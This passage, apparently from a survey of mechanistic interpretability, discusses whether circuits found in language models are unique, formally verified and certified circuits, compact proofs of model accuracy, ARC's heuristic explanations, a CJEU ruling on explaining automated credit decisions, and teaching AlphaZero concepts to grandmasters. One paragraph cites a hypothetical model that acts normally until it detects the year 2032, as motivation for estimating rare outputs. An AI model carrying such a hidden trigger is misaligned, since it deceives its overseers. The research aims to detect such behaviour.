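The criterion in those experiments was fairly loose, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues also ran Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning method with two objectives. When the objective rewarded only choosing the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token, a stricter requirement that fewer circuits can meet, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%.

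### Whether different edges mean a different mechanism

Two circuits can also differ in their edges while carrying out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, and must copy D as the next token. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a control mixture. They used ACDC to find three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

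The circuits looked specialised because those for rare tokens were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
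|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that seemed specific to one band helped the other bands almost as much. The small advantage on their own band disappeared when removed edges carried zero instead of an activation from another prompt. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. They think that ACDC must select among interchangeable routes and that small differences in the prompts determine which ones it keeps.

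A test that finds no difference between circuits is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue tells the model to copy a token from the prompt and the other tells it to recall an answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%.

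This is good evidence that the copying circuits are not specialised by frequency. It is weaker evidence that they work in the same way. A test based on answers can separate the two rules in the control task because they give different answers to the same question, but methods that always give the same answer are harder to distinguish. For example, overwriting one stored value separates the two circuits from Geiger and colleagues' pair-comparison task, although both are right on every input.

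Whether the copying circuits count as different therefore depends on the measure. Their edges differ, but their accuracy on other bands is nearly the same. The result is different again when timing is measured, because the full models settle on a rare token in later layers than a common one, and this gap grows with model size. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

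Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement on IOI. He varied seven choices that published studies make differently, including the search objective, the replacement rule and the metric, and obtained circuits from 7,561 combinations of settings. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less. Agreement in function was also barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When he turned each circuit into a statement for a regulator about where the behaviour arises, the most common statement placed it in the early layers and the second most common placed it in the late ones.

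Mahale's result shows that the reply of Makou and colleagues may not hold for every set of circuits that reasonable methods produce. It does not refute the reply, because he included many poor circuits. A third of the 7,561 had only ten edges, and functional disagreement was greatest among the smallest circuits. Nearly all of the copying circuits, by contrast, recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale also stresses that he studied one model and one task. When he compared only circuits of equal size and pooled the results, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits. His circuits therefore carry some information about the model, although their advantage over random circuits does not hold at the largest sizes.

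*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Explanations of random networks

A method can also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in some regions of the salmon's brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) collects similar results for neural networks. For example, sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

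In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful". They calculated significance as

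p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 4 of 100 copies match the trained model, p is 5 / 101, or about 0.05. If none do, it is about 0.01.

The result depends on what the comparison randomises. Another test used probes to predict the location of places from activations in Pythia 160M, keeping the model's initial representations of words and randomising only the later layers. The initial representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This comparison separates what training added in the layers from what the initial representations already contained.

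Tests like this can show that a finding depends on training, but not that it is unique. All 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, so none was the only one to do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation would be the one with the lowest expected error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, along with the uncertainty from limited data.

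### More tests, several answers or a shared core

The paper illustrates one response with a network that copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both units passes every test.

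This is the most promising response for the explanatory view. The network contains one explanation relative to these tests, and it includes both routes. Each small circuit is then a true but partial account of what is enough for the behaviour. However, the full account could be long. The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found together use nearly a quarter of the model's edges, and a full account might have to include most of these. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and if researchers allow unrestricted translations, more interventions will not help. Anyone who believes in a single ur-explanation needs evidence that singles it out, and current criteria for circuits do not provide it.

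A second response is to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On the pragmatic view, two circuits that support the same predictions and interventions may be equally good, and it is a mistake to demand a unique one. Most candidates still fail the tests, so not every explanation is acceptable. The pragmatic view doesn't help with Mahale's circuits, which locate the behaviour in different parts of the model. An engineer who wanted to change the behaviour would need to know whether to edit the early layers or the late ones.

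The third response is to keep only what the alternatives share. In the network with units A and B, the two small circuits share nothing, although the behaviour needs at least one of them. In the copying experiment, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues had more success with edges that appeared in at least three conditions, which recovered nearly all of the accuracy in every model above 70M.

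Under the explanatory view, a majority vote yields a candidate for what belongs to the network, but the result also depends on the search method. Repeated runs of one algorithm may agree because the algorithm favours certain edges, just as autoencoders with an L1 penalty agree partly because the penalty favours certain features. A core that different methods found independently would be better evidence. On the copying task, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size overlapped by 28% to 60%, and the overlap was lowest in the largest model.

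## Circuits and explanations that come with proofs

Researchers have tested every circuit described so far on a sample of inputs, replacing the parts of the network outside the circuit with a few chosen values. A circuit that passes may still fail on an untested input or replacement value. Processor designers sometimes avoid this problem by proving that a system behaves correctly in every case within a stated range. Some researchers now attach proofs of this kind to circuits, and others use the proof to measure how good an explanation is.

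### Agreement over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits with a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and an unwanted kind of output. It either finds an input in the range that produces the unwanted output or proves that none exists. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each activation over the whole range. If those bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the range into smaller cases and checks each one.

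Their first guarantee is input robustness. We take a few example images and allow every image z that differs from one of them by at most ε in any pixel. The circuit C is input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every allowed z

f_G(z) is the full network's logit for the correct class, and f_C(z) is the circuit's logit when all other parts of the network are set to fixed values, which were zero in the experiments. The researcher chooses the tolerance δ.

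Testing a circuit on sampled inputs can miss errors at nearby inputs. Suppose a toy network outputs max(z, 0) + 20 × max(z − 1, 0), and the proposed circuit contains only the first term. At z = 1 both output 1, but at z = 1.1 the full network outputs 3.1 and the circuit outputs 1.1. With a tolerance of 1, the circuit passes a test at z = 1 but is not robust for ε = 0.1.

The second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the example x fixed and lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that the full network would give them on some allowed image z. The circuit's logit must stay within δ of f_G(x) for all of these values, so the result no longer depends on which of them a researcher picks.

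Verifiers work on one network at a time, but both conditions involve two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier searches for an image on which their logits differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives z, the circuit receives x, and extra connections copy the full network's activations into the places outside the circuit. The verifier then searches for a z that moves the circuit's logit too far from f_G(x), which the researchers compute in advance.

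### Six gates and four kinds of minimal circuit

Robustness alone is easy to achieve, because the full network counts as a robust circuit of itself. Researchers also want the circuit to be small, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a network of six gates. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and any value XORed with itself gives 0. The gates are:

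- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network XORs the outputs of all six gates. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, which leaves x₂. A selection of gates is a faithful circuit here if XORing their outputs gives x₂ for all four inputs.

| Notion | Requirement | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular gate breaks the circuit | All six gates | Without v₁ the result is 0, but v₆ does nothing |
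| Locally minimal | Removing any single gate breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of gates breaks it | v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither gate works alone |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer gates | v₁ | One gate is enough |

The five-gate circuit that Hadad and colleagues offer as their quasi-minimal example is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its gates changes the output. The full set of six gates is a better example because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

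Even subset-minimality does not pick out a single circuit. This network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and the four pairs made of one gate from {v₂, v₃} and one from {v₄, v₅}. They suggest different accounts of the network, since v₁ passes on the second input directly, while each pair combines the first input with a comparison of the two inputs. Only requiring the fewest gates picks out v₁, and in a larger network several circuits could tie for the fewest.

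### The number of checks

The basic search is greedy, like ACDC. It checks components one at a time and removes each one if the circuit still passes the chosen test without it, so one pass over n components takes n checks. On the six gates, starting from v₆, the search removes only v₆, because removing any one of the other five would then break the circuit, and it returns those five gates even though one would be enough.

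Repeating the greedy pass until it removes nothing more guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to n + (n − 1) + … + 1 checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with only about log₂ n checks. The whole network passes the test and the empty one fails, so if we remove components in a fixed order, the test must fail at some step. The search finds such a step by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. For the smallest image classifier in the study, with 31 neurons, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes 5 checks, a single greedy pass takes 31, and finding a locally minimal circuit takes at most 496. Testing every subset would take about two billion.

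The greedy search gets stuck on the gates because adding a part can break a faithful circuit, as when v₂ is added to v₁. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding parts never turns a pass into a failure, and prove that a single greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that a test is monotonic under certain conditions if it requires input robustness over one region and patching robustness over another region that contains the first. When a component joins the circuit, it takes the value it has on the current input. The test already allowed that value as a replacement, so enlarging the circuit adds no new cases to the test.

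This argument requires that every mixture of activations from two allowed inputs can also be produced by some single allowed input. This condition is hard to meet because the neurons of a trained network all depend on the same image and usually can't take every combination of their separate values.

To search for the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such set. For example, if removing a breaks the network, and so does removing b and c together, then a faithful circuit needs a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. Each further set can raise this lower bound. With enough sets, the smallest selection of components that includes a member of every set is itself the smallest faithful circuit.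 In some runs, the greedy circuit was already as small as the bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid searching through the explosively growing number of subsets. They studied networks made only of layers of neurons and treated each neuron as a part. The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one input. They proved this problem NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one without the running time growing explosively with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

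Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network has few layers, and no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

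Other questions are easy to answer. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, which has one part that certainly matters and may have many that do not. A simple test on each neuron finds those that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC does well because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think experiments so far suggest otherwise.

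### Results on small image models

Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy search with two tests. The first compared the circuit with the network on three images of one class, and the second used the verifier to compare them across the whole region around those images. They found about a hundred circuits for each task and test, then used the verifier to check which circuits from the first test were robust. The table gives averages.

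| Task | Parts in the network | Size, tested on images | Share that were robust | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

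A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same pattern at every position in an image. The search without proof took less than half a second on every task. The percentages exclude the circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which were at most 5% of the total.

The change in size is modest, so most circuits that pass a test on three images lack only a few parts. Yet most of the circuits found by sampling could differ from the network by more than the tolerance when the same images were changed too slightly for a person to notice. Circuits found with zero or average replacement values did somewhat better in the tests of patching robustness, where between a third and two thirds were robust.

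The size of a certified circuit depends heavily on the input region and the tolerance chosen beforehand. For the digit network, allowing each pixel to change by 0.005 gave circuits averaging 14.5 of the 31 neurons, and allowing 0.05 gave 28.8. With the region held fixed, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 logits cut the average from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. For the network that classifies everyday objects, the circuits proven robust to patching kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network does little to explain it, even with a strong guarantee.

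In one run, the method for finding the smallest circuit returned a circuit with no parts. This empty circuit had a valid proof because it passed the test for that image, region and tolerance. Hadad and colleagues excluded the case, but the case shows that a proof of agreement need not identify any mechanism.

The proof also does not supply labels for the circuit's components. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit contained a filter that the other circuit lacked. Hadad and colleagues looked at the filter's activations and suggested that it strengthens the signal in the lower part of the picture, where the disturbance was concentrated. This is a reasonable guess from a single image, made without the verifier.

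The digit network has 10,479 weights, while the language models in circuit studies have hundreds of millions or more. Verifiers can now handle some image models with millions of weights, but transformers remain difficult to verify.

### A circuit that survives a change of examples

A verifier can show that a circuit agrees with the network near the chosen images, but a search that started from different images might have returned a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the search. They take any existing search method and run it many times:

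1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat 1,000 times, and count how often each component ends up in a circuit.
4. Include a component if its chance of selection is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its chance of being left out is above τ. If neither holds, abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

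Their settings for images were p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Suppose someone replaces one example. A random subsample that omits this example is the same as before, and 60% of subsamples omit it. The replacement can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so a component that had 95% keeps at least 55%. With two replacements, only 0.6² = 36% of subsamples are sure to stay the same, and the 95% could fall to 31%. In general, the majority is safe for r changes to the dataset, where

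r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For these settings, r is 1. With larger sets of examples, the researchers can delete more of them each time, and the guarantee covers up to 59 changes. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because they estimate the votes from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues say that each certified component's membership is guaranteed to stay the same. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker guarantee, that a certified component cannot go from mostly included to mostly excluded. A component that falls from 95% to 55% still has a majority but no longer clears the threshold, so the method could abstain on it if run again on the changed dataset.

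The certified circuits were usually smaller than those from the underlying search. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they needed 12.9% of the model's edges to choose the right name every time, compared with 30% without certification. Unlike exact verification, the method doesn't need to analyze the network's internal calculations, so it works on any model the underlying search can handle. The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one, because they can share most of the computation.

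Accuracy is a weaker argument for these circuits. The certified circuits for an image classifier scored 95% on ordinary photographs, against 78% for the full network, and 94% against 7% on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% for crocodiles. High scores show that a circuit contains parts that favour the right class, but they do not help to explain a network that gets 93% of the second set of photographs wrong.

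A search could also achieve stability trivially, by ignoring its examples and always returning the same circuit. Two search methods could each produce a certified circuit, and the circuits could still differ. The guarantee therefore removes only the disagreement that comes from the choice of examples.

### The length of a proof as a measure of understanding

Proofs can test an account of how a model works, as well as a choice of which parts to keep. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used them this way in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 copies of a small transformer, with one attention head and no neurons, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

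The researchers first worked out the algorithm. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, 40 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 38, or about 92% of the total. The head therefore copies mostly 40, and the model outputs 40.

They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proofs that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular model. The argument is short, so the proof's length is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

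| Proof | Facts about the model that it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model; the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises steadily with size, whatever the last number is | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

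The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and counts the right answers, which establishes the exact accuracy with certainty. But the method would work equally well for any other network with the same inputs and outputs, because it uses no facts about the network's internals. The last column measures how much the proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour, given everything the proof assumes about its structure. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, so the proof is equivalent to a complete table of the model's outputs.

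The cubic proof is about four million times shorter because it uses the model's structure. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if a mixture of smaller numbers could make the model answer incorrectly, at least one of those numbers could do so by itself. For the input 7, 12, 40, 30, the proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain 40, the final 30 and one of the other numbers at a time. Writing this proof requires knowing how the attention head combines its inputs.

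Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, but their guarantees were also weaker. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Mean ablation, used in circuit studies, replaces the remaining activations with their average, whereas the proof in effect gives them the most harmful values. This is a much harsher test of an explanation, and an interpreter can't pass it by choosing a convenient replacement.

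The accuracy of the explanation mattered as well as its length. Several of the shortest proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. This assumption was more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others, and among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for the models it fitted better. The relation was loose, even in the type of proof where it was clearest, but it gives a way to grade explanations without asking people whether they find them convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general.

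Small errors may prevent the method from scaling. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the individual errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than their actual combined effect, which made the guarantee useless. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 100. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. They also acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the model, which they had already interpreted by ordinary means.

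### Rival accounts of networks that combine permutations

Proofs can be more useful when researchers disagree about the mechanism. Several research teams have studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that results from doing one and then the other.

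Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer whose matrix fits the product best. Stander and colleagues examined similar networks and proposed instead that neurons sort rearrangements into classes that share an effect, such as sending the first object to third place. If one step moves the first object to third place and the next moves the third object to fifth, the combined rearrangement must send the first object to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer. Both groups supported their account with evidence from inside the networks.

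In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu, Jaburi, Gross and others compared two earlier accounts of how networks compute group operations by trying to turn each into a compact proof of accuracy. Neither account alone gave a useful guarantee. They then found further structure in the networks that connected the two accounts, and a proof using this structure guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects.

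This is good evidence that the earlier accounts left out something that matters for the answers. It doesn't prove that either was false, because a short proof might exist that nobody found. The new account may also be incomplete for the other half of the networks. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so checking every one is enough to learn how accurate these networks are. The short proofs were useful for comparing the explanations.

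### An estimate in place of a reader

If worst-case assumptions make long chains of approximations worthless, one response is to estimate what typically happens. Gross and colleagues suggest this, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, has made it a central aim. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, in which the explanation is a mathematical object instead of a text.

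Such an explanation can use a neuron's weights to calculate its average output without running it. If a neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and no added constant, and its inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the weighted total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron changes negative totals to zero, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate made by averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

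Suppose a second neuron has the same weights, and we want the average product of the two outputs. If we assume that the neurons vary independently, we multiply their average outputs and get about 3.98. The true value is 12.5, because the two outputs are always equal. Knowing that the weights are the same lets us correct the estimate. An explanation in this sense is a collection of such facts that a procedure uses to make an estimate. It's a good one if the estimate is accurate for the amount of computation used, whether or not a person could follow the explanation.

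Surprise accounting grades these explanations by how much they reduce total surprise, including the surprise in the explanation itself. Suppose a network answers yes on all 16 of its possible inputs. If each answer is treated as a coin toss, this is 16 bits of surprise. An explanation might point out that one large constant outweighs everything else in the final sum. If the constant itself carries 5 bits of surprise, the explanation reduces the total from 16 bits to 5. A list of the 16 answers also removes the surprise in the network's behaviour, but the list contains 16 bits itself, so the total stays the same. This puts the objection to brute force in numerical form.

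In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) settled on the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). ARC's "matching sampling principle" partly formalizes the belief behind this goal, which is roughly that a suitable analysis of a network should always do at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Anyone can check whether a method meets this standard by comparing its estimate and the sampling estimate with the right answer.

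Sampling is weakest for rare events. If a model does something disastrous on one input in ten million, a million random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. It still requires running the model on inputs, so its success is not evidence that an explanation can replace those runs.

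The most recent account of the programme is *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the organisation's executive director. It bases the plan on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume about their subjects. The author thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so a training procedure that can produce a capable network could also be used to search for the reasons the network works. The author thinks this is less likely than not.

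No such explanation exists yet for a large model. The essay points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The author gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the author thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

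## Who the explanation is for

The Alignment Research Center's explanations are inputs to a procedure that estimates something about a network, so people don't need to be able to read them. Most other researchers want explanations that people can follow, and people differ in what they can follow and what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the best explanation depends on who is interpreting it. It is theory-laden because it depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and beliefs, and on which kinds of explanation they find easy. It is value-laden because it depends on what they want to do with it.

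### One network, several readers

This seems to conflict with their claim that a trained network contains its own unique explanation, the ur-explanation, but the two claims are compatible if faithfulness depends on the network and the choice among faithful accounts depends on the reader. For the small network that does addition on a clock, one reader may want trigonometric formulas and another a picture of a hand turning round a dial, and both accounts could be faithful to the network.

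A network is harder to explain when it uses concepts that its readers lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation is a compression that helps someone understand. On that view, a pattern that nobody could ever understand would belong to the ur-explanation but wouldn't explain anything to anyone. People may be able to learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good translation. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, may be impossible to put into human terms.

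Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of the systems it covers, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations, while in its weak form they can understand most of it. The explanations would also have to be fairly short, and their length would have to grow more slowly than the number of parameters and not depend on the number of possible inputs. They give no argument that either form is true, and they accept that interpretability cannot succeed if the weak form is false. The explanatory view therefore depends on a claim about what people can understand as well as a claim about networks.

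### A contract for ten euros a month

Readers also differ in what they need to know. Researchers who want to understand a model's mechanism ask how it handles a whole range of inputs. A person turned down by a model usually asks about that one decision and what they can do about it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had made its prediction.

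When CK tried to enforce that ruling, an expert appointed by a second court proposed that she receive, among other things, her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The agency would also give her the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

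The Court of Justice held that European data-protection law gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the right exists to help people contest fully automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

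Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the straightforward explanation, a record of every step, on similar grounds. But a researcher could at least start with the formula, while CK probably could not use it at all. The explanation that suits CK would not satisfy the researcher. Learning that she would have passed with a different address would give CK something to contest, but the researcher still would not know how the formula combines address with age.

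Under the ruling, a simple explanation must still be accurate. It must describe the procedure the agency used, and the agency must explain why the result of that procedure differs from the favourable score it gave CK. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A judge might therefore see the formula while CK receives a plain account of it.

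Readers may misunderstand even a plain explanation. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations are produced, separates the analyst's reading of the evidence from the recipient's reading of the analyst's account. Each person reads through their own mental model, so two people can take different meanings from the same display. Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question. A judge can decide that a letter to applicants looks clear, but only a test with applicants would show whether they understand it.

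### Thirteen chess concepts

CK already knows what an age and an address are. Explaining is harder when the audience lacks a concept the explanation needs. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, offers examples of both situations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

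AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction in activation space, using as few neurons as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and used positions that fitted the same pattern as examples of it.

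The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if directions drawn from AlphaZero's own games could rebuild it more accurately than directions drawn from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

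Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
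| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if Black's king had not been weakened.

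The improvement is evidence that people can learn something from a network's internal concepts, but Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. There were only four participants, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, although players at that level do this anyway. A player who matches AlphaZero's move may have learned a similar concept that leads to the same move, rather than AlphaZero's own. The experiment is also a weak test of Explanatory Optimism, because the first filter discarded concepts that even another version of AlphaZero could not learn, and any alien concepts AlphaZero has were probably among them.

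The grandmasters learned without being told what any concept was. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find the move. They also found it hard to say exactly what united two puzzles from the same concept.

### A word for what the model means by "good"

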